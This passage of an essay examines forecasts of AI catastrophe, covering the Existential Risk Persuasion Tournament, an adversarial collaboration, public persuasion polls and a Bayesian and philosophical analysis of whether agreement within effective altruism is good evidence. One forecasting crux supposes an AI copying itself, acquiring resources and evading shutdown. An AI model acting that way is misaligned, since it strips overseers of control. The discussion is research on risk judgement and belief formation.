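Even the experts' change is hard to interpret. Karger notes that other things were going on at the time, such as news about AI safety, and puts little weight on the result. Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. If the most persuadable ones left, the tournament understated how much debate can change people's minds.

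*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive converged during the tournament, with the standard deviation falling by 38%, while the standard deviation of the experts' estimates grew by 35%. A few very distant dates can inflate a standard deviation, so the experts' figure may reflect a handful of people. The superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their agreement has the same weakness as agreement among effective altruists.

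Forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to be less worried. The top fifth of experts on this measure gave a 3% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while superforecasters as a group gave 2.13%. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, and they were no better than experts at predicting experts. Experts who scored well had therefore partly learned what superforecasters think and may have moved towards their views in the process, so the pattern may not mean that better judges see less danger.

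### Why so few people moved

Karger read the debates as they happened. He thought some were excellent, while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one typical exchange, an expert relied on estimates from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and they got no further.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a participant who was more worried about AI than most of his fellow superforecasters. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had disappointed people before. McCluskey had the most success with a man who thought it a great mystery how an AI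 could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

McCluskey also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were intelligent people who thought AI was overhyped, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them. An advocate who has spent years among people who accept the first steps of an argument gets little practice defending those steps. The tournament may therefore have tested how well insiders explain their case to outsiders as much as how good the case is.

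Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation that applies to both sides. If the participants had weighed evidence about the distant future as ideal reasoners do, their views should have converged. The paper argues that they looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, especially on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. It found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run, as the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey overestimated other members' support for AI as a cause.

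Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk of disaster from pandemics or nuclear war also tended to give higher estimates for AI. Karger suggests that this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, though he adds that the link could be reasonable because AI could itself make pandemics and wars more dangerous. If the first explanation is right, much of a person's risk estimate comes from an outlook that arguments about AI did not create.

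### People chosen because they disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study with 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.1%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) is the full report, and *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises it.

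In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to work out together what would settle their dispute. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their views. He saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have helped.

The institute had four hypotheses about the gap:

- The participants had not engaged properly with each other's arguments.
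- They expected different things to happen in the next few years.
- They agreed about the near future but expected different things further off.
- They differed in their basic view of the world, for example in how well they expected governments to respond to a danger.

Karger thinks the evidence counts against the first two and supports the last two. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. They expected the best of these to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

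One crux was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. For their numbers to be consistent, the absence of such a finding should lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%. They were therefore 99% sure that this crux would leave their view almost unchanged in 2030.

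The two groups gave similar answers to two questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The institute also asked about a set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including AI killing half of humanity, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. That set is broader than extinction, so the 30% is not directly comparable with the 0.1%. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about when the danger arrives.

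For someone who gives the far future most weight, that difference matters less than it seems. In the earlier formula *p* × *f* × *N*, the number of future lives lost, *N*, is almost as large for a disaster in 2600 as for one in 2060 if humanity could otherwise last for millions of years. The delay mainly affects *f*, the fraction of the risk that work done now could remove. A sceptic who became a longtermist might rank AI high without changing her forecasts if she thought the benefits of early work would last.

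The organisers chose people for disagreeing, which limits what the study can show about persuasion. Most participants, whether sceptical or concerned, had probably already heard the other side's arguments without being persuaded. Their stubbornness therefore does not show how the arguments would affect someone with no settled opinion.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, which gives a partial check on whose forecasts to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have been resolved, on subjects that include bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

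The superforecasters made at least one clear mistake about AI. Their median guess for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $63 million. The superforecasters also expected AI to take until 2060 to pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, while the experts expected this in 2045.

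But the groups' forecasts differed little or not at all on three questions about how AI would perform on standard tests by 2030, so those answers cannot show which group is right. Karger had expected something like this. It is hard to tell from the start of a curve whether it will stay flat or rise steeply, and people who disagree completely about 2100 may make the same prediction for 2025.

The institute has since started a larger project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of more than 300 computer scientists, economists and technologists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The surveys are due to run for three years and are mainly about the progress and effects of AI.

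Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the newest figures on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the panel defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

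In 2022 the superforecasters expected a machine to pass the Turing test 15 years later than the experts did. In 2026 they expected AGI, a much higher bar, three years sooner than the experts did. The questions and the people differed, so these forecasts don't show that superforecasters changed their minds. But superforecasters as a group no longer seem to expect powerful AI later than experts do.

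The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent test results that the median expert on its panel is also substantially underestimating progress. People who warned that AI would advance quickly have therefore been closer to right about its speed, as Matthews conceded in 2026. None of the resolved questions was about whether advanced AI would escape control or kill people on a large scale, which is where the two sides disagreed most.

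### The arguments in front of the public

The tournament's organisers also asked several hundred members of the public the same extinction questions. They recruited these people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The public respondents did not go through the four months of debate. Their median answers were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance from all causes, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

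The organisers then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying by lightning, and the median estimate for AI fell to one in 30 million. When the organisers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that the danger was tiny. An ordinary person's "2%" may mean little more than "unlikely". The superforecasters and experts did not take this test, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed.

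AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a poll in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed Americans arguments for AI risk. Grace calls it "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis. The main figures come from PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary. About 570 people took part. When the arguments came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons affected both their first estimate and how far it moved, which matters for every experiment that measures persuasion by a change in people's risk estimates.

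A commenter on the AI Impacts blog found it embarrassing, "as a human", that a counterargument could reverse the effect, and suggested following each one with a reply. That might show whether people had weighed the counterargument or just reacted to its existence. But an argument that persuades people only when nobody answers it is in a weak position, and so is a movement whose newcomers mostly hear objections together with replies. In titotal's story, Emily had heard a polished reply to each of the sceptics' points before she made up her mind, unlike the Americans in this poll who saw counterarguments.

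Other experiments report much larger effects, but they are worse tests. In a pilot by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% said it had made them more concerned, including 21% who said much more. These are self-reports, and participants in a study can usually guess which answer the researcher hopes for. *Paper Summary The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk* describes a study that gave Americans and Dutch people news articles or videos about extinction from AI and questioned them before and after. The study had no control group, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the material from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

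It is also easier to become worried than to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which could mobilise them. Messages about threats to jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The critics' theory implies that young men, at least, should respond to messages about existential risk. They may have responded more than other people did, but they still found other messages more moving.

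By contrast, the Harvard audience was self-selected, and its median estimate was already in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match. An evening with a speaker is a stronger intervention than a paragraph on a screen, but one would also expect this difference if the people who attend are those whom such arguments persuade.

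### Weak arguments or cautious judges

The superforecasters' scepticism has two main explanations. The first is that the arguments for AI risk are not very good. Superforecasters are skilled at weighing evidence, most had no stake in the movement, and the people who made the case to them could win money by making it well. Their written reasons included substantive objections. Several teams pointed out how hard it would be for an AI to kill almost everyone, including people in the Sahara and uncontacted tribes, who would pose no threat to it. This objection concerns the tournament's own definition of extinction and is not a misunderstanding, though a reader may think that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way.

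The second explanation is that superforecasters are themselves a selected group. They earned the title on questions with answers a few months or years away, mostly about politics and economics, where things usually go on much as before. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about whether some dramatic change will happen, and one always says 2% while the other always says 15%. If two of the changes happen, the first forecaster's average squared error is 0.020 and the second's is 0.037. Lower is better, so a tournament would promote the first. If 15 of the changes happen, the second does better, with 0.128 against 0.144. Ranking people on questions where change is rare therefore favors a habit of giving low probabilities, which does badly on questions where change is more common.

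Real superforecasters adjust to the question in front of them, so the example is exaggerated. But before the tournament began, its designers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find early signs of how things will turn out. Skill at forecasting also does not guarantee a low estimate. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9%. According to Astral Codex Ten, the reason may be that Metaculus is popular with rationalists who worry about such risks. Selection may therefore affect estimates on a forecasting site as much as it affects those within effective altruism.

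If the superforecasters' estimates were low mainly because of caution about unprecedented technology, they should have risen sharply once the superforecasters assumed that the technology existed. After the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median among the 78 superforecasters who answered was 1%, compared with the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The median among the experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%.

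Some of the superforecasters' apparent fourfold rise may come from the wording of the follow-up question, which asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament itself, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes at 1%. Even so, most superforecasters who imagined AGI within 50 years still thought humanity would almost certainly survive the century. The institute also went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most did not want to change their answers.

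This counts against the idea that superforecasters couldn't imagine powerful AI. They may still be too confident in people's ability to cope with it. Their earlier tournaments would have rewarded a habit of expecting the world to cope. The 2024 collaboration also found that the two sides differed more in their general outlook than in their beliefs about AI's abilities.

### Low estimates and high priority

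The tournament's results on concern differ from its results on risk estimates. Before and after the debates, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among the various threats to humanity. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share every time. This is compatible with their low estimates of AI risk, because other threats may be even less dangerous or already have more people working on them. The superforecasters, for example, thought extinction from AI about ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

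However, the participants had all volunteered for a tournament about threats to human survival, and they could choose only among catastrophes, not problems such as malaria or factory farming. Their answers suggest that people who did not join the movement would, like effective altruists, put AI well ahead of pandemics among such threats. They do not show that these people would rank AI beside or above global health.

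The debates did not lead the superforecasters to put AI first either. A third question asked them to divide $50 billion among these dangers in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on them. They gave AI the largest share when they signed up, but after four months of hearing the arguments, they gave the largest share to nuclear war and put AI second.

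## What agreement within a selected group is worth as evidence

If selection explains most of the agreement about AI among effective altruists, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, but that is no reason to think they are wrong. How much weaker the evidence is can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose each person, judging independently, has a 60% chance of agreeing with some claim about the danger of AI if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. One person's agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If ten people picked at random all agree, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58.

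Suppose the ten belong to a movement, and people who agree with the claim are five times as likely to be members as people who don't. Selection of about this strength raised concern from 10% to 35% in the earlier odds model. If the claim is true, 60 of every 100 outsiders agree and 40 don't, so there are 5 × 60 = 300 agreeing members for every 40 dissenting ones, and 88% of members agree. If the claim is false, 40 of every 100 outsiders agree and 60 don't, so there are 5 × 40 = 200 agreeing members for every 60 dissenting ones, and 77% of members agree. One agreeing member therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.88 / 0.77, or about 1.15, and ten multiply them by about 3.9.

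The table gives the number by which to multiply the odds for different strengths of selection.

| How many times likelier believers are to be members | One agreeing member | Ten agreeing members | One dissenting member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1.50 | 58 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 15 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| Only believers admitted | 1 | 1 | nobody to ask |

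Agreement never lowers the odds that a claim is true, however strong the selection. If someone gave the claim a 5% probability and mistook the ten members for ten random people, their agreement would raise her estimate to 75%. When she learns of the fivefold selection, she should lower it to 17%, but she has no reason to go below 5%.

A dissenter inside the movement is stronger evidence against the claim than a dissenter outside it, because the movement has a smaller share of dissenters than the population does, and the gap is wider if the claim is true. One dissenter outside the movement offsets one person who agrees, but with fivefold selection, one dissenter inside it offsets nearly five people who agree.

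Effective altruists are far from unanimous. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70% of respondents put AI at or near the top of their priorities. If seven out of ten random people agreed with the claim, the odds that it was true would rise about fivefold. In the movement with fivefold selection, the same result would multiply the odds by 0.35, making the claim less likely, because 77% of members should agree even if it is false. That reversal depends on the invented figures. If people agreed 30% of the time when the claim was true and 20% when it was false, agreement from seven members out of ten would multiply the odds by about 1.5, compared with 11 for random people. In both cases, selection removes most of the evidence that a 70% majority seems to provide.

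Surveying thousands of members would not solve the problem unless someone knew how strong the selection was. In the first example, 88% of members would agree either if the claim were true and believers were five times as likely as nonbelievers to be members, or if it were false and believers were about 11 times as likely.

### What the calculation assumes

Independence matters most. If all ten people took their opinion from the same book, their agreement counts as one opinion and multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 58 without selection, and by 1.15 with fivefold selection. If they relied on two books, it multiplies the odds by 2.25 without selection and 1.3 with it. Effective altruists read many of the same authors and discuss them with each other, so treating even ten members as ten separate judges probably overstates the evidence.

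The 60% and 40% may also overstate how well people's opinions track the truth, since nobody has much experience with AI catastrophes. If people agreed with the claim 51% of the time when it was true and 49% when it was false, agreement among ten randomly chosen people would multiply its odds by only about 1.5, so there would be little evidence to lose through selection.

The example also assumes that members formed their opinions before joining, but a movement can select for receptiveness instead. Suppose every member first hears the argument after joining, and people this receptive accept it 90% of the time if its conclusion is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Ten members who accept it then multiply the odds that the conclusion is true by about 3.2, slightly less than the ten agreeing members did in the first example.

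Finally, agreement is evidence only for claims that are true or false regardless of what people want. Many effective altruists prioritize AI partly because of the weight they give to future people or to small chances of very large effects. Their agreement on those values is not evidence about what AI will do.

### Cohen at Oxford

The calculation shows how much members' agreement is worth as evidence to other people. A member who learns that selection shaped the group also has to decide how much to trust her own belief. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about beliefs that people hold partly because of factors unrelated to whether the beliefs are true.

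The best-known example comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to conclude that, "in some sense of 'because'", he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

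Cohen thought the problem extended beyond philosophy. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* he compares his strongly political upbringing to a religious one. Each produces intense belief in things that most other people think are false, often obviously false, and a powerful feeling of unity with fellow believers. Cohen still kept his radical egalitarian views. Boot's essay of the same title examines the argument that seems to show this was irrational and concludes that the argument is fallacious.

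Oxford influenced what Cohen believed, so his worry applies more directly to effective altruists whom the movement persuaded, and to those whose temperament or reading had made them receptive to the argument before they heard it, than to members who already worried about AI when they joined. Recruiting people who are already worried does not influence their belief. Such a member learns nothing about her own reasoning when she finds out that the others also joined already convinced. She should give up only the extra confidence she got from being surrounded by people who agreed.

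### What the philosophers would require

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and justifies it. Similarly, a member might believe that AI is dangerous because the movement showed her a sound argument, and that cause would not make her belief suspect.

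White doubts that irrelevant causes are a problem separate from disagreement. He thinks any force in Cohen's worry comes from the fact that equally able people looked at the same arguments and reached another conclusion. He considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that this should trouble Cohen, and attributes that to disagreement as well.

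The imaginary Harvard resembles a movement whose doubters have left. Suppose ten members agree about AI, and eight others who heard the same arguments disagreed and left. A visitor would meet only the ten who agree, but all 18 opinions together multiply the odds that the ten are right by only 1.5^10 × (2/3)^8, or 2.25. On White's view, then, a member should ask who disagrees with her, including people who have left, and whether they are as well placed to judge as she is.

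Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, imagines Fred, whose parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood. Fred realises that if the coin had landed the other way, he would have had very different politics on essentially the same evidence. According to Schechter's reply, Elga defends a view very different from the natural response that Fred should become less confident. Elga is stricter about disagreement. In a 2007 paper, he held that people who encounter disagreement should judge how likely they are to be mistaken without relying on the disputed reasoning. An effective altruist who took this advice could not dismiss a sceptical forecaster as a poor judge just because the forecaster gives a low estimate of AI risk.

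Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) applies a similar rule to beliefs with irrelevant causes. In her main example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video, then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. You find the evidence overwhelming and buy your grandmother a puppy. You then learn by email that half the participants saw subliminal messages that made them misread the data, and that all of those people ended up believing what the messages suggested. The experimenters won't tell you which half you were in.

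It would be circular to argue that you must have been in the lucky half because pets do help and you believe they do. Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it.

Vavova does not say how far to revise, but a numerical example gives some idea. Suppose you started with no view either way, and that people who see no messages find the data convincing 90% of the time if pets help and 10% of the time if they don't. Without the email, you should be 90% confident. If there is a 50% chance that you saw messages that would have convinced you whether or not pets help, you should be only 63% confident. A 30% chance gives 72%, and a 70% chance gives 57%. Your confidence falls a long way even at 30%, because being convinced makes it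 more likely that you saw the messages.

For a member, the subliminal message might be a temperament that would have led her to accept the case for AI risk however good or bad it was. She knows much less than the participant, because nobody has told her that half the members have such a temperament. The New York University students most sympathetic to effective altruism also found the argument about AI only slightly more plausible than their classmates did.

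Vavova also explains when Cohen should doubt his own belief. He chose Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and he thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers. If they are equally good and their students reach opposite conclusions, some of those students are wrong. Cohen has no independent reason to think the mistaken ones are at Harvard, so he should lose confidence. But if Harvard's leading philosopher had been charismatic and Oxford's dull, Cohen could suspect Harvard students of following a guru, and he could keep his belief.

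A member who applied the rule would set aside the arguments about AI and ask whether her group judges such questions as well as the people who disagree with it. If she thinks both judge equally well, she should become less confident. She may keep more of her confidence if she has separate evidence that the sceptics are worse placed to judge. For example, superforecasters underestimated the cost of training AI, which people can check without taking a view on catastrophe. However, this evidence concerns the speed of AI progress, not its danger.

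Neither White nor Vavova would require a member to have independent evidence that she is reliable. White is suspicious of this demand because it leads to scepticism about everything, and he thinks people must sometimes "endorse [their] own reasoning from within". Vavova agrees that the demand is too strong. Her weaker rule requires people to revise a belief only when they have actual evidence of error, which she thinks avoids general scepticism without letting them vouch for themselves in the way White allows. If someone's whole system of beliefs rested on the one in question, they would have nothing left to judge it with, and the rule would not require them to give it up. Few members are in that position over AI. But some may have learned from the movement how to weigh small probabilities against enormous stakes, and a way of reasoning is harder to set aside than a single conclusion.

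That way of reasoning suggests another reply, that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they weigh it differently. A comment on the forum post *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* gives a possible example. Many people don't work on AI risk because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely, whereas effective altruists are more inclined to ask how unlikely it is and reason from their estimate. If both habits are reasonable, a member might think she has nothing to worry about. Vavova answers that people can still fall short of their own standards. A member who believes in careful estimates but copied hers from a friend has made a mistake by those standards.

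### Judging the arguments directly

The most common reply to worries about selection is to ignore who believes a claim and look at the arguments for it. The forum essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* agrees that an advocate's bias doesn't refute her claim, but adds that facts about an advocate are evidence too. Suppose someone who is unsure whether God exists hears the case from a Christian apologist. Even if he finds it persuasive, he should discount it somewhat, because she has probably chosen the considerations that favour her side.

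The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took a harder line than the essay. He held that someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even overwhelming evidence of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the news about the hypnotist contains no information about Maine.

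Judging an argument directly works best for the parts that outsiders can check, such as how quickly AI systems have improved at a given test. It works less well for qualitative claims, such as the one about power-seeking. A member who joined partly because she finds such claims convincing learns very little by rereading the argument and being convinced again.

People also know their own side's reasons better than the other side's. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) discusses whether this explains Cohen's case. If the other side's reasons are at least as strong when considered impartially, and each side holds its belief only because it knows its own reasons better, then a person who realises this should lose the belief immediately.

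The 2024 adversarial collaboration on AI partly tested this possibility. Its participants came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their views. So unfamiliarity with the arguments probably wasn't the main reason those 22 people disagreed, though it may be for a member who has seen only the movement's own summaries of the objections.

### Selection for good judgement

Selection can also make a group's agreement better evidence. Chess clubs attract people who are good at chess, so agreement among their members about a position is worth more than agreement among random passers-by. Effective altruism might likewise attract people who care about evidence and are good at weighing it.

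Suppose instead that members are much better judges than those in the first example, drawn from people who agree with the claim about AI 80% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false. With the same fivefold selection for agreement, ten agreeing members multiply the odds by about 28. That is seven times the multiplier for the less skilled members, but half the multiplier for ten random people chosen without regard to whether they agree. A single dissenter from this group multiplies the odds by 0.15, which offsets almost six agreeing members.

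People who say that a group has good judgement need evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed belief. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* suggests three tests for distinguishing insiders' knowledge from their bias. The first is whether insiders do better than others on related questions, for example by anticipating changes in expert opinion. The second is whether better thinkers tend to move towards the belief or away from it. The third is whether people who encounter the subject before considering the alternatives are more likely to end up with the belief than people who encounter it afterwards.

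A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, offers mainly evidence of the first kind. The movement uses "epistemics" to mean the practices that shape what a community believes. The blog series *Epistemics* counts attitudes to authority and ways of reporting uncertainty among these practices. The post's writer, who works for the research organisation Forethought, used to wonder whether the movement had taken up ideas about AI because they were accurate or because they spread easily. Meeting the movement's leading thinkers reassured the writer, who found them clever and meticulous and learned that groups of careful people had discussed their ideas at length before publication.

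The author then points to the movement's record. Effective altruists said AI would be a big deal when most people doubted it. They warned about pandemics before COVID-19 and stressed the value of foreign health aid before the Trump administration cut it. The author also thinks they were right about longtermism, which most people reject.

The prediction about AI is the best of these. It was early and unpopular, and people who think the danger is exaggerated can agree that it came true. The pandemic warning was also correct, but other people had given similar warnings, and a good test would compare how likely each group had said a pandemic was. A commenter disputed the example about aid, arguing that critics had faulted the movement for treating aid as a problem of finding the best charities and largely ignoring politics, and that politics then destroyed far more aid than the movement could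 replace.

Longtermism is not evidence that the movement reasons well. Another commenter pointed out that it is a commitment about values, and that citing it as a success assumes the conclusion, which Vavova's rule forbids. The author thinks the arguments for longtermism are strong, but people disposed to find them strong are the ones who would join. A sceptic who thinks the arguments are weak would take the movement's agreement on longtermism as a sign of poor judgement.

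The same commenter criticised a habit of putting invented numbers into a simple model and presenting the result as a forecast. The commenter's example was *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, whose forecasters later moved their date to 2029. Another commenter objected to the confident presentation but gave the forecasters credit for the correction.

The author also argues that effective altruists reject convenient falsehoods. Almost none of them believe that AI uses alarming amounts of water, though people who worry about AI might be expected to. This is a good kind of evidence, because selection for concern about AI cannot explain agreement on a point that makes AI look less harmful. The evidence would be stronger if the belief were more convenient for effective altruists. It is more common among critics of AI who have little sympathy for effective altruism, so rejecting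 it may have been easy for members.

The author writes that crowds tend to be wiser than individuals. That advantage depends on independent judgment, which careful discussion reduces. Ten brilliant people who have talked an idea through may well produce a better argument than any of them would alone, but their unanimity should count more like one judgment than ten. The author concedes that members hold many beliefs for "largely sociological reasons", and that some hold, with extreme confidence, implausible beliefs imported from the rationalists.

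The other two tests from *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* give mixed results. People who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys shifted towards AI, but nobody has measured whether the better thinkers shifted furthest. The evidence on order of exposure is that members' priorities differ according to the organisation that brought them in, but members also chose which organisation to approach, so their priorities may have differed beforehand.

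People who change their minds against their own interests and commitments are better evidence than people who conclude that their existing interest is the most important in the world. The essay's example of the second kind is Oliver, an opera lover who concludes that donating to the opera is also the best way to improve human welfare. A programmer who joins effective altruism and decides that the best cause is programming computers safely is in Oliver's position, unlike a doctor who gives up malaria research for AI safety. Wiblin said that most of the people he knew who worried about AI early on had begun elsewhere. The essay says that effective altruists who become convinced of the importance of the far future often go on favouring poverty or animal charities for newly invented reasons. Its author could not think of good examples of similar behaviour among supporters of far-future causes,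 and suspects that personal bias or a selection effect may explain this.

### Sceptics are selected too

Members can also reply that sceptics are a selected group. Superforecasters earned the title on questions where dramatic change was rare. People who thought computer science a danger to humanity might have chosen another field. People who find talk of human extinction absurd do not read about it, and many critics of effective altruism disliked the movement before they formed a view on AI.

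The arithmetic supports this reply. If people who reject the claim are five times as likely to belong to some sceptical group, ten members who all reject it multiply the odds by about 0.25, which exactly cancels the effect of ten agreeing effective altruists selected with the same strength. A worried person in the sceptical group multiplies the odds by 1.96, compared with 1.5 for a worried person picked at random. If AI researchers were selected for optimism about AI, the fact that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of disaster would be stronger evidence of danger than the same result from an unselected group.

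However, the two selection effects cancel out only if they are equally strong. People also join the AI profession for its salaries and interesting problems, so it probably selects less strongly for views on AI's dangers than a movement in which many members treat AI risk as a central concern. Selection for low probabilities in general, as among superforecasters, also differs from selection for doubts about AI.

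Most people outside effective altruism have never considered the arguments about AI risk, so their silence doesn't show that they reject them. If they are equally likely to be silent whether the claim is true or false, their silence is not evidence either way, however many of them there are. A sceptic who cites the size of the unconvinced majority therefore makes the same mistake as an effective altruist who cites how many people at a conference agree.
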